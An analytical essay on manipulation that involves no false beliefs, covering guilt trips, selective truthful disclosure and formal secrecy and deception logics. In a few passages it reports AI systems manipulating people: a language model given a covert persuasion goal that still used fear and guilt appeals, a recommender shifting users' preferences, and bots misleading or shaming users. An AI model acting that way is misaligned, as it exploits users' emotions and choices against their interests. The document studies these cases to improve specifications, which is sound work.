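# Manipulation without false beliefs, and whether definitions based on knowledge can capture it

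## Manipulation that does not rely on false beliefs

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people commonly find objectionable. Philosophers long discussed it in passing, often in medical ethics, where the worry is that a patient manipulated into agreeing to a treatment has not validly consented. They have since made it a subject of its own, prompted by advertising, politics and software. Many of the standard examples involve lies, but some do not, and those make manipulation hard to define precisely.

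In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. Over a weekend together, he repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to that dangerous country. Janice feels very guilty and cancels the trip. Barnhill adds that Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and how. Suppose that she is, that her parents really would worry, and that she has her own, accurate view of how dangerous Brazil is. Then Mike has manipulated her even though she is wrong about nothing, including what he is doing.

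Mike did not deceive Janice, because to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that one takes to be false. He did not coerce her either. Coercion takes options away or attaches a threat so strong that no reasonable person would resist it, and Janice could still have got on the plane. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons. According to the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Mike could have made such an argument about Janice's savings, but he relied on something else.

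Many ways of influencing people are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and many of them are harmless, such as dressing up for a job interview. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, calls the "neither coercion nor rational persuasion" formula crude and points out that even rational argument can serve a manipulator. The extra clause about what people find objectionable narrows the category but doesn't settle which influences belong in it. Surface features don't settle this either. In a second story of Barnhill's, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should return the money, and she returns it out of guilt. The guilt and the repetition are the same as before, but this time Barnhill judges that there was no manipulation.

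These stories involve a person's beliefs, preferences, awareness and emotions. A belief is something she takes to be true, though it may be false. A preference is how she ranks outcomes, regardless of how likely she thinks they are. Her awareness is the part of her knowledge that she has in mind and can reason with, and attention moves things in and out of it. Emotions, such as guilt or fear, may or may not fit the situation.

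Mike could have manipulated Janice in any of the four ways. He could have told her, falsely, that the airline had gone bankrupt. He could have kept mentioning the hotel bill, even though she already knew the exact amount. He could have made her feel guilty, as he did. Or, starting twenty years earlier, he could have raised her to prefer staying at home. Only the first requires her to believe something false. In practice the four overlap, and a guilt trip seldom works through guilt alone. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) pictures the manipulator as adjusting levers of belief, desire and emotion, but stresses that emotions also direct attention, as when fear makes someone focus on an approaching tornado.

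### Five cases

In the first case, an adviser earns a commission on one of two funds. She tells her client only truths that favour that fund and leaves out the truths that favour the other. She influences him through his beliefs, since he knows more than he did but his information is one-sided. He may conclude, perhaps falsely, that the fund is the better one, but he only needs to think somewhat better of it than before. Game theorists have a version of this case. In the model of *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a player changes what her opponents do purely by truthfully disclosing moves to which she has committed herself.

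In another example, a woman is choosing between two job offers and knows the pay, hours and commute of both. Her brother wants her to take the first, so whenever they talk he steers the conversation back to the second job's commute. She learns nothing from him, but her attention shifts to the commute and she gives it more weight when she decides.

Janice's guilt trip is the third case, and it works on emotion.

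In the fourth example, a video service trains its recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees next) to keep people watching over many months. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them, so a system that shifts users towards those tastes scores better in training. A user who began with a mild interest in several subjects ends with a strong interest in one. Her preferences have changed, but she may have no false beliefs, even about what she now likes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues described this incentive and reproduced the shift in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), but said that nobody had yet measured how far it happens in practice. *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds a reason to expect trouble even without long-run training: clicks and viewing times correlate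 poorly with what users, on reflection, want to want. Neither account requires any human to intend the change, which is awkward for definitions of manipulation that require a manipulator with a plan.

In the last example, from Cohen, a seller who wants more than the market price for a house has read about marketing techniques and scents the house with pine before a viewing. The scent leads buyers to overvalue the house. The seller has not hidden any defects or given any false answers, and the buyer can keep using the scent after she moves in. The scent influences how she reasons from what she sees to a price.

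Unlike the other cases, the pine scent can involve a false belief. A buyer may think the house is worth more than it is, though nobody said anything untrue. (A buyer who knows the market price, but likes the house more and pays more, has no false belief.) If the seller meant the first buyer to misjudge the value, he deceived her under the definition given above. Cohen thinks this shows the definition is too wide and would reserve the word "deception" for convincing someone of a falsehood. Whether or not this counts as deception, a test that checks the buyer's beliefs against the facts could detect the false belief in the pine scent case. It would not detect the manipulation in the brother's talk about the commute, which involves no false belief.

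### The view that manipulation is a kind of deception

For a long time many writers assumed that manipulation always involves deception. Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), proposed a test with two questions: is the interference deceptive, and is it contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it? The assumption is appealing because the word "manipulation" suggests sneakiness, as Goodin noticed, and because Iago, the stock example of a manipulator, ruins Othello by leading him to a false belief about his wife. Noggle suspects that the assumption also explains why philosophers had written so little about manipulation, since if manipulation is wrong only because deception is wrong, the ethics of deception already covers it.

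In the case of Janice's weekend, Mike's interference is contrary to her will but not deceptive, so by Goodin's test he has not manipulated her.

Her case is not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, opens with ten tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to do what he wants instead of what she plans to do. Some fit Goodin's account well, such as exaggerating the advantages of his option or making Tonya doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Others do not. Irving can charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, convince her that her friends will disapprove, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. Whether the remaining tactics fit depends on the details. He might heighten a fear she already has, put her in a mood that makes his option seem more fitting than it is, or make her feel bad about herself and offer his option as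 the cure.

A test for false beliefs misses nagging and sulking for different reasons. A nagged person learns nothing after the first request, whereas someone who hears that her friends will disapprove, or that Irving will sulk, learns something that may well be true. Noggle gives an example that falls between the two. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. Gretel already knew where he wanted to eat, so he need not be trying to change what she believes. He wants her to give his preference more weight than their agreement allows.

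The philosopher Radim Bělohrad gives the most sustained defence of the old view. He argues that manipulators always conceal their true intentions, and that this deceives the target by giving them a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, attacks both steps. Against the first, he lists manipulations that the target sees through. In one, a daughter makes a trifling decision about her own life, and her mother asks how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter knows that the decision is none of her mother's business and sees exactly what is going on, but admits that it tends to work on her anyway.

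The daughter does not believe she has done wrong, so her case also answers a suspicion one might have about Janice, that guilt always involves believing one has done wrong and that in a guilt trip this belief is false.

Bělohrad replies that although the target may see through the manipulation, we should ask whether the manipulator could announce it and still succeed. Cohen doubts that this is the right test, because announcing that one could make someone feel guilty is different from making them feel guilty. He adds that some influences work even when announced, citing growing evidence that patients respond to placebo pills even when the doctor tells them the pills are placebos.

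The other option, reclassifying every transparent case as coercion, seems much too strong. It assumes that an influence must be irresistible if it works on someone who sees it. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors, and the practice is profitable even though the doctors know why the representatives are there. It would be strange to say that the representatives coerce the doctors. Cohen also observes that, if open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could clear himself of all blame by proving that someone had openly seduced him.

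Cohen has the stronger argument. The exchange does depend on judgments about cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that not everyone will count all of Irving's tactics as manipulation. If we reserved the word for deceitful influence, we would need another name for what happened during Mike's weekend, but whatever was objectionable about it would remain so.

### Whether knowledge and belief are enough

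A test based on knowledge might still capture manipulation that is not deception. Cohen objects to Bělohrad's second step on the grounds that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving her, which gives her a false belief. But ignorance is a fact about what a person knows, so a test could count it. We can call a definition a knowledge-state definition if it classifies an influence using only what the person knows or believes before and after it, and whether those beliefs are true. Computer scientists define secrecy in roughly this way: a secret is safe from an observer if nothing she sees lets her rule out any possibility for what it is.

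Every definition of this kind must classify two episodes the same way if the person starts with the same knowledge in both and ends with the same knowledge in both. A pair of such episodes in which only one is manipulation would therefore refute the definition. Janice's case may provide one. Suppose Mike had said once, over breakfast, that he and her mother would worry, and Janice had thought about it and decided that the holiday was not worth their worry. She would end with the same beliefs about Brazil, her savings and her parents as she does when she gives in on Sunday night.

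The match is not perfect, because the Janice who gives in also remembers a weekend of badgering. A defender could count that memory as part of what she knows and make the verdict depend on it. It is not obvious how far this can go before the definition stops being about knowledge. This leaves open whether any test confined to knowledge and belief can separate manipulation from other influence and, if none can, what else a test must include. Widening the test from falsehood to ignorance does not capture Janice's case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, but Janice had both.

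The answer matters to anyone who wants to prove that a system does not manipulate its users. A proof covers only the property that someone specified. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification, which defines how a system should behave, from validation, which addresses the question "did I build the right system?" A system can have a flawless proof of the wrong property and still fail validation.

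Deception is an appealing property to formalize because researchers can define it without access to anyone's inner states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts such a definition from Ward and colleagues. A system S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T accepts φ, φ is false, and S does not operate as though φ were true. Researchers can test for this by changing the system's inputs and observing whether its behaviour changes. But the definition requires T to accept something false, so a system proven never to have deceived anyone in this sense could still do to its user what Mike did to Janice.

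There is some evidence that the gap is real. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, a covert goal, such as winning someone's support for a public policy, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the person. They then used a second language model to check Gemini's responses in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 8.8% of responses, compared with 30.3% when the researchers explicitly told Gemini to use such cues. Across conditions, the most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and maligning other people as outsiders.

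False promises are among the eight cues, so some of the flagged responses may still have been deceptive. A cue's presence also doesn't show that it influenced anyone, and across the whole study the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how often participants changed their minds. Still, the instruction not to deceive did not eliminate the cues.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes reliable criteria for identifying manipulation the first requirement of non-manipulative design. It gives the example of a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of himself for ordering a particular meal. Because he did order the meal, a guarantee that the assistant never leaves him with a false belief about what he bought or ate would not prevent this message.

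## How definitions over knowledge states work

Computer scientists have worked out knowledge-state definitions most fully for secrecy. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill 2008) defines secrecy by what one agent knows about another. Its framework covers any group of agents, whether people or programs, who exchange information over time, so it can describe an adviser and her client as well as a spy and a cipher.

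### States, runs and information sets

In a small example, a manager has to text a colleague a secret bit h, which is 1 if a deal is on and 0 if it is off, and a rival can read the texts. The manager and the colleague tossed a coin in advance to choose a second bit, the key k. The manager texts h XOR k, which is 0 if h and k are the same and 1 if they differ. The colleague knows k, so he can work out h, but the rival sees only the text.

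Each agent has a local state, containing all the information she can access at a given moment. The manager's local state contains h and k. The rival's is empty until the text arrives and then contains one bit. A global state lists every agent's local state and the state of the environment, which is anything else that matters. A run is a complete possible history, represented formally as a function from times to global states. Since h and k determine everything that happens in this example, there are four runs. A point (r, m) is run r at time m, and a system is a set of runs.

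Write r_i(m) for agent i's local state at the point (r, m). Her information set at that point contains every point at which her local state is the same:

K_i(r, m) = { (r′, m′) : r′_i(m′) = r_i(m) }

The rival's information set consists of the points she cannot tell apart from the actual one. If she has read a 1, the set contains two points, one where h is 0 and k is 1, and one where h is 1 and k is 0.

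An agent knows a fact if it is true at every point in her information set. The rival knows that h and k differ, because they differ at both points, but she does not know h. This knowledge is idealised, since an agent knows everything that follows from her local state, however long it would take to work out. Halpern and O'Neill acknowledge that this makes their definitions a poor fit for most ciphers, which are safe only because breaking them takes too much computation.

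### Total secrecy and f-secrecy

Agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to agent i if every information set of i meets every information set of j:

K_i(r, m) ∩ K_j(r′, m′) ≠ ∅ for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′)

In other words, whatever i has seen, she cannot rule out any state that j could be in.

The manager does not meet this standard, because a rival who reads a 1 can rule out the state in which h and k are both 0, even though she has learned nothing about the deal. Total secrecy protects everything in j's state, but usually only part of it needs protecting. Halpern and O'Neill therefore introduce a function f that picks out that part, which here is h. Total f-secrecy requires that i's information set always include at least one point for each possible value of f. The manager maintains total f-secrecy. The rival considers all four runs possible before the text arrives, and afterwards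 she still considers two possible, one in which h is 0 and one in which h is 1.

Total secrecy is also impossible when everyone can see a clock, because i can then rule out any state that j is in only at other times. One of Halpern and O'Neill's weaker versions requires only that i never rule out that j is in a given state at some time during the run. In the example, h never changes during a run, so a clock would not help the rival.

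An equivalent definition uses facts. A fact depends on j's state if j's local state alone determines whether it is true, as the manager's local state determines whether h is 1. Then j maintains total secrecy with respect to i exactly when i never knows any fact that depends on j's state, except trivial facts that are true at every point of the system.

To prove this, suppose that j maintains total secrecy and that φ, a fact that depends on j's state, is true at some point (r′, m′). Then φ is true throughout K_j(r′, m′), because j's state is the same at all those points. Because of total secrecy, i's information set always shares a point with K_j(r′, m′), so i considers φ possible and cannot know that it is false. Conversely, let φ be the fact that j is in the state she has at (r′, m′). If i can never rule φ out, i's information set always contains a point where φ is true, which must be in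 K_j(r′, m′). The same result holds for f-secrecy if we treat the value of f as the whole state of an extra, imaginary agent.

These definitions protect only what the modeller has put into the states. Halpern and O'Neill illustrate this with another XOR-based system, adapted from earlier work. At each step, the system shows an insider a random bit y. The insider then types a bit, and an outsider sees the XOR of that bit with y. The insider's typing is perfectly secret in the possibilistic sense, since whatever the outsider sees is compatible with either input. But an insider who wants to leak a bit x can type x XOR y. The outsider then sees (x XOR y) XOR y, which is x. Halpern and O'Neill attribute this to the model, which recorded what the insider typed and saw but left out her strategy. When her strategy is added to her local state, the system correctly fails the definition of secrecy.

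### Why secrecy needs probabilities

Now suppose the deal is equally likely to be on or off, but the manager and the colleague chose their key carelessly, so that k is 0 with probability 0.9. The table gives the probability of each run with a fair key and with this biased one.

| h | k | Text | Fair key | Careless key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
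| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The same four runs are possible with either key, so the information sets are the same and the manager still maintains total f-secrecy. But a rival who knows about the careless key and reads a 1 can calculate that h is 1 with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If she reads a 0, h is 0 with the same probability. She can't rule out either value of h, but if she always guesses that h equals the text, she will be right nine times in ten.

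Halpern and O'Neill make the point with a more extreme case. Bob types a word chosen at random from n words, and the system shows it to Alice. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray hits the system and Alice sees a random word instead. Since a cosmic ray is always possible, Alice can never rule out any word. But when she sees a word, her probability that Bob typed it rises from 1/n to 1 − ε(n − 1)/n. With 1,000 words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, it rises from 0.1% to about 99%.

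Their probabilistic definition requires that i's probability for each of j's states not depend on what i has seen. Equivalently, i's probability for any fact that depends on j's state must always be the same number. (If i can see a clock, the number may differ from one time to another, but not from one run to another.) With the fair key, the rival's probability that h is 1 is always one half, whereas with the careless key it starts at one half and moves to 0.9 or 0.1. Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy for ciphers likewise requires that seeing the encrypted message not change the observer's probabilities.

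### From secrecy to influence

Secrecy limits what an observer can learn about someone else, whereas a ban on manipulation would limit what someone else can do to the observer. Total secrecy is also symmetric. If the manager maintained it with respect to the rival, the rival would maintain it with respect to the manager, because whether two sets overlap does not depend on which we name first. Manipulation is not symmetric, since Mike manipulated Janice without her manipulating him.

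Some definitions in computer security do concern effects. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that a classified user have no effect on an unclassified one. We could similarly require that an adviser's choice of what to say not change how likely her client is to see, believe or do any particular thing. An adviser who satisfied this could not manipulate her client. She also couldn't give him helpful advice, such as telling him that a fund charges 2% a year, because he might then avoid the fund.

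Secrecy has a similar problem. A login page that rejects a wrong password gives an attacker some information. For databases that publish statistics about individuals, Halpern and O'Neill acknowledge that their definitions would rule out releasing anything useful. They suggest shortening the list of facts that the observer must not learn, or setting a numerical limit on how much information may leak. For influence, a list of permitted effects is more promising than a numerical limit, which would not work well because a doctor's good advice may change a patient's plans far more than a guilt trip does.

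In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) show how hard it is to draw up such a list. They define a language agent as an AI system that acts only by producing text. They count its communication as manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, for any of three reasons: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person faced a penalty from the agent for not complying. They concede that this definition may be too broad, since it can cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that briefly plant a false belief. They accept the breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour. That is a good reason to use the definition to flag conversations for review, but a weak reason to make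 it a rule that a system must never break.

Halpern and O'Neill's framework suggests a simpler list, although they do not discuss influence themselves. It permits any effect that leaves a person better informed and forbids effects that leave her misinformed or less informed. Suppose that the influence takes place between time m and a later time m′ in run r. The two tests are:

- No false belief results: every fact that the person believes at m′ and did not believe at m is true.
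- The person ends up knowing at least as much: every run that she considers possible at m′ is one that she already considered possible at m.

(The second test compares runs because some knowledge simply expires. Someone who knew at eleven that it was not yet noon hasn't lost anything by one o'clock.)

The adviser who mentions the 2% charge passes both tests. If she lies about the charge and the client believes her, she fails the first. An influencer fails the second only by destroying knowledge. Suppose Irving makes Tonya doubt that she locked the door until she no longer remembers locking it. Her information set then once again includes runs in which she left it open. Someone with perfect recall, whose local state always encodes everything she has been through, could never lose knowledge this way, so any influencer would pass the second test with her.

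### Adding false belief to the framework

The first test needs a notion of belief, which the framework so far lacks. Knowledge cannot replace it, because in this framework a person can know only what is true. Her information set contains every point at which her local state is what it actually is, including the actual point. She knows a fact when it is true at every point in the set, so any fact she knows is true at the actual point. If we replaced "believes" with "knows" in the first test, every influence would pass, including every successful lie.

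Logicians who study deception solve this by adding a belief relation. In *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021), each person has an information set as before, but finds only some of its possibilities plausible. She believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones. At least one possibility has to be plausible, but the actual one need not be.

In their example, John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website tells him that a certain drug will cure it and is not addictive, although the bot has information that the drug is addictive. John's information set contains possibilities in which the drug is addictive and others in which it is not. After reading the message, he finds only the latter plausible. He therefore believes that he can safely take the drug for as long as he likes, so he buys it and starts taking it. He still doesn't know anything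 false, because his information set still contains the actual situation, even though he no longer finds it plausible.

Bonnet and colleagues, like Halpern and O'Neill, assume that if a person cannot distinguish one possibility from a second, she cannot distinguish the second from the first either. This implies that whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. John does not know that the drug is safe, because it isn't, so on this account he must know that he does not know it. That is hard to reconcile with his having been deceived. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) avoids this consequence by using a weaker logic of knowledge. In that logic, whatever a person knows is still true and she still believes it, but she may wrongly believe that she knows something.

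Bonnet and colleagues also connect beliefs to choices. They build on Lorini and Sartor's *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, which adds operators to a logic of action to represent how one agent's choices affect what another would rationally choose. Each possible course of events is good, bad or neutral for John. The bot changes his beliefs about where each option leads, but not his options or how he ranks the possible courses of events. When his wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous, she hides them, so he has to stop taking them. Bonnet and colleagues call her method regimentation and the bot's method persuasion, and they present influence as working by changing options or beliefs. If Ann had instead made him feel guilty about the cost of the pills, which he already knew, her method would fit neither description.

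### What formal definitions of deception add

Most formal work on deception uses a belief relation of this kind and adds conditions on the deceiver. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) formalizes a classification by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan in a logic of action and belief, with separate definitions for deceiving by action and by omission. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2015) adds intention and communication to define lies, bullshit, half-truths and withholding information.

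The definitions disagree about which conditions matter. According to the survey *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), Sakama and Caminada require the deceiver to believe that the proposition is false, but allow for unintended deception. Ordinary usage and the definition of deception in the previous section both require intention. Under another definition in the survey, the deceiver need not say anything untrue. He offers evidence that he believes, expecting the listener to jump to a conclusion that he, the deceiver, does not believe. For example, a seller might truthfully mention that two other people viewed the flat this morning, when both have already turned it down. If the buyer concludes that she has competition, this influence fails the first test even though the seller said nothing false.

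Withholding information is harder for the tests to detect. Reviewing this literature in *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari (2024) explain that someone who withholds everything aims to stop the other person from forming any belief about the matter. If he succeeds, she has no new false belief and knows no less than before, so neither test detects the withholding. To detect it, a test would have to compare what she knows with what she would have known if he had spoken.

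Icard and Fervari also distinguish false beliefs from false observations. Someone absorbed in her thoughts can see a car go by without forming a belief about it, so Icard and Fervari's logic represents what people observe separately from what they believe. They use it to model a trick in which a magician appears to pass a coin from one hand to the other while keeping it hidden in the first. A stricter version of the first test could forbid false observations as well.

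The conditions on the deceiver are needed to rule out innocent remarks. Suppose Tonya believes that her train leaves at five, when it leaves at a quarter to. A stranger truthfully tells her that it is half past four, and she concludes that she has half an hour. She has a new false belief, so the stranger fails the first test, though he has only told her the time. The formal definitions of deception avoid this verdict by considering what the speaker believed or intended. A knowledge-state definition can't, because it uses only the states of the person influenced. We might amend the test to excuse false beliefs that follow from a truth together with the person's own earlier mistake. But that would also excuse a stranger who knew the timetable, noticed her mistake and told her the time so that she would miss the train.

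Leturc and Bonnet define a manipulator as someone who deliberately uses another agent as a means to an end while making sure to conceal this from the victim. They model concealment as the victim's lack of knowledge and leave lack of awareness for future work. They list emotional blackmail among the forms of manipulation, but their definition covers it only when the victim doesn't know that someone is using her. The lucid Janice does know, so on this definition Mike did not manipulate her.

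The first test also has a gap like the one that led to probabilistic secrecy. An adviser could raise her client's confidence in a falsehood from 50% to 90% without his ever fully believing it. Requiring that an influence never lower a person's confidence in the truth would close this gap, but it would also rule out honest evidence that happens to point the wrong way. The rival who reads the manager's text with the careless key becomes 90% confident in a value of h, and one time in ten that value is wrong. Her confidence in the truth then falls from 50% to 10%, although nobody has tried to mislead her.

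A more reasonable requirement would be that the influence not lower her confidence in the truth on average. The text meets this requirement, since her average confidence in the true value rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But an average over runs, like secrecy, is a property of the whole system. It could show that an adviser's general way of giving advice tends to leave clients better informed, but not whether the adviser manipulated a particular client on a particular occasion.

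## Steering a choice with true information

The two tests in the previous section permit any influence that gives a person no new false beliefs and takes away none of her knowledge. But an influencer can pass both tests and still steer her choice to benefit himself at her expense. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, by Sergei Artemov and Benjamin Prud'homme, presents a small game in which this happens.

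### A landlord with two shops

To illustrate the game, suppose player A is a baker who wants to rent a shop. Player B owns two, one on the left side of the street and one on the right. After she signs a lease, he will decide whether to renovate the shop she chose. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each of them.

| A rents | B's reply | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left shop | Leaves it as it is | 0 | Less than 3 |
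| Left shop | Renovates | 2 | 3 |
| Right shop | Leaves it as it is | 1 | Less than 2 |
| Right shop | Renovates | 3 | 2 |

B does better by renovating whichever shop A rents, so he will renovate in either case. A does not know this and cannot give even a rough probability that he will renovate, so she picks the shop with the better worst case. Game theorists call this the maximin rule. Her worst case is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so she rents the right shop. B renovates it, and she gets 3 while he gets 2.

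Suppose that before A signs, B truthfully tells her that he will renovate the left shop if she takes it, and she believes him. Her worst case on the left rises from 0 to 2, while her worst case on the right is still 1. So she rents the left shop, which gives her 2 instead of 3 and B 3 instead of 2.

A has no false beliefs at any stage. Before B speaks, she considers four combinations possible, because he might or might not renovate each shop. Afterwards she considers two possible. Both sets include the actual combination, in which he would renovate either shop, so B's statement passes both tests. In real life, A might take his silence about the right shop to mean that he would leave it as it is, a false belief that the first test would detect. But in the game, B can steer her choice without this inference, because she doesn't know whether he would renovate the right shop.

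B's statement works only because he doesn't also tell her that he will renovate the right shop. If he had, she would have known that the right was worth 3 and the left 2, and she would have chosen the right. In the lecture slides *Knowledge and Games*, Artemov (2009) concludes more generally that "nothing but the truth can be misleading". More knowledge raises the payoff a cautious player knows she can get, but it can lower the payoff she actually gets. Only knowing the whole truth ensures that she actually does better.

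### Which outcomes B can bring about

Artemov and Prud'homme extend this to longer games, in which A and B take turns and each makes n moves, always choosing between two options. The game has depth 2n and 4ⁿ possible outcomes. No player gets the same payoff from two outcomes, so A never faces a tie. She now has to consider her own later moves as well as B's. She works back from the end of the game, assuming that at each of her moves she will choose the option with the better guaranteed payoff, and that at each of B's moves he might choose any option he has not ruled out.

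B can reveal some of his future moves in advance, and he always keeps his word. Artemov and Prud'homme call a path through the game "possible" if, once B has revealed his moves along it, A's guaranteed payoff at each of her moves is strictly higher from staying on the path than from leaving it. An outcome is "inducible" if a possible path leads to it.

They prove that B can bring about any inducible outcome with at most n disclosures. In the proof, B reveals all his moves along a possible path to the outcome. By the definition of a possible path, A does best by her own rule if she stays on the path at each of her moves. B stays on it because he keeps his word, so the game follows the path to its end. B has only n moves on the path, so he needs at most n disclosures.

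B needs few disclosures compared with the size of the game. If each player makes ten moves, the game has more than a million possible outcomes, but B can reach any inducible one with at most ten disclosures. He doesn't have to disclose what he would do elsewhere in the game. A disclosure near the start also rules out more outcomes than one near the end. In one of the paper's examples, where each player makes two moves, B's earlier disclosure removes four outcomes from A's consideration and his later disclosure removes only one.

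The theorem does not give the number of inducible outcomes, and its proof is short because most of the argument is already in the definition of "inducible". In the story of the two shops, the outcome in which A gets 0 is not inducible. To lead her to that outcome, B would have to reveal that he would leave the left shop as it is. The left shop would then be worth exactly 0 to her, and she would take the right shop, where she gets at least 1. The other three outcomes are inducible, though B has no reason to want the one in which she gets 1.

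In larger games, B may be unable to induce most outcomes. Artemov and Prud'homme work through a game in which each player moves twice and A's payoffs for the sixteen outcomes run from 0 on the far left to 15 on the far right. If B reveals nothing, A can guarantee herself 2 by going left or 10 by going right. No disclosure can get her to go left, because the best outcome there is worth only 7. On the right, B cannot lead her to 8 or 9, because at her second move she could turn away from them and be sure of at least 10. For the same reason, he cannot lead her to 12 or 13, since she could be sure of at least 14. B can induce only 10, 11, 14 and 15.

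In this example, every inducible outcome gives A at least the 10 that she could guarantee herself at the start. A's original guarantee holds in all of these games, because each disclosure rules out some of B's possible moves, and the worst case among the remaining moves can't be worse than the worst case among all of them. So B can never push a cautious A below that guarantee, but she can lose anything she would have received above it. The baker could be sure of 1 and would have received 3, and she lost part of the difference because of B's statement.

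B also has to find the path that suits him best. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the game, and Artemov and Prud'homme leave finding an efficient method to future work. In a long negotiation, a person might struggle to find the most useful truths to reveal, even though he would need only a few.

### Knowledge manipulators

Game theorists had already studied this kind of influence. Artemov and Prud'homme cite work from 1990 by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir on a "maven", an informed person who affects the outcome of a game by choosing what to tell the players. They also cite Gerbrandy, who showed in 2007 that telling people part of what one knows can work better than telling them everything.

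Artemov and Prud'homme build most directly on Artemov's earlier work and on the "knowledge manipulator" of Rohit Parikh, Çağıl Taşdemir and Andreas Witzel. This manipulator makes no moves in the game but influences its outcome by arranging what the players know or consider possible. Parikh and his co-authors could have treated her as another player, but they kept her separate to emphasise that she only controls information. The editor of a consumer magazine might be in this position if she chose which true facts to print about two competing products. In Artemov and Prud'homme's game, the manipulator is himself a player, and he discloses his own future behaviour.

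Artemov's slides contain an example that falls between these two. A doesn't know whether two other players, B and C, will act rationally. Going left guarantees her 2, though she would in fact get 4. B truthfully reveals that C is rational, so A now knows that going right guarantees her 3. She goes right and gets 3. B gets 4 without making a move, much more than he would have had otherwise. C gains too, so he has no reason to tell A that B is also rational.

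### How much depends on A's caution

A's caution makes sense when her interests and B's are strictly opposed. B would always choose the reply that is worst for her, so her worst-case assumption would be correct and true information could only confirm it. Artemov notes that in such games the players' knowledge makes no difference to the solution. The landlord can steer the baker because their interests partly coincide, as both want a renovated shop.

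In *Rational decisions in non-probabilistic settings*, Artemov argues that when a chooser has no probabilities, maximin is the only rational method that gives a definite answer and relies only on knowledge. But a real baker would usually have some idea of what landlords do. If she knew B's payoffs and knew that he acts on them, she could work out that he would renovate either shop. She would then rent the right one and learn nothing new from his statement. So the result depends on both her ignorance about B and her caution.

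It also fails if A compares best cases. The best case is 2 on the left and 3 on the right, both before and after B speaks, so she rents the right shop whatever he says about the left one. But a different truth can lead an optimist to the worse shop. Suppose B will not renovate either shop. If he says nothing, an optimistic A rents the right shop, hoping for 3, and gets 1. If he truthfully tells her that he won't renovate the right shop, its best case falls to 1, while the left shop's best case is still 2 as far as she knows. She rents the left shop and gets 0. Unlike the cautious baker, she ends up with less than she could have guaranteed herself, which was the 1 from the right shop.

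Next, suppose that A uses probabilities and maximises her expected payoff. Let p be the probability she assigns to B renovating the right shop. She expects 1 + 2p from that shop. Once B has promised to renovate the left shop, she can be certain of 2 there, so she prefers it whenever p is less than one half. If p is 0.4, she expects 1.8 from the right shop and believes that B's promise has gained her 0.2, when it has actually lowered her payoff by 1.

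This assumes that she learns nothing about the right shop from the promise. She might reason that a landlord who would renovate one shop would probably renovate the other, and raise p above one half. The game does not let her ask him, but in practice she could, and an evasive answer would be a warning.

Someone who reasons with probabilities can still lose as the baker did, and this does not contradict a classical theorem of I. J. Good. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes the theorem as showing that a person who judges by her own prior probabilities should always use all the information available to her. The theorem is about the payoff she should expect given those probabilities, and by that standard B's promise was good news.

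People who reason from worst cases don't have even this protection. Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who is deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis when she learns the patient's address. She knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but not in which ones or by how much. Suppose that one in three such patients has tuberculosis and that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If she ignores the address, she diagnoses flu every time and is wrong in a third of cases. If she uses it, she has to allow that the proportion of patients from that neighbourhood with tuberculosis could be anything from none to all. Her safest policy is then to toss a coin, whatever the address is, and she is wrong half the time.

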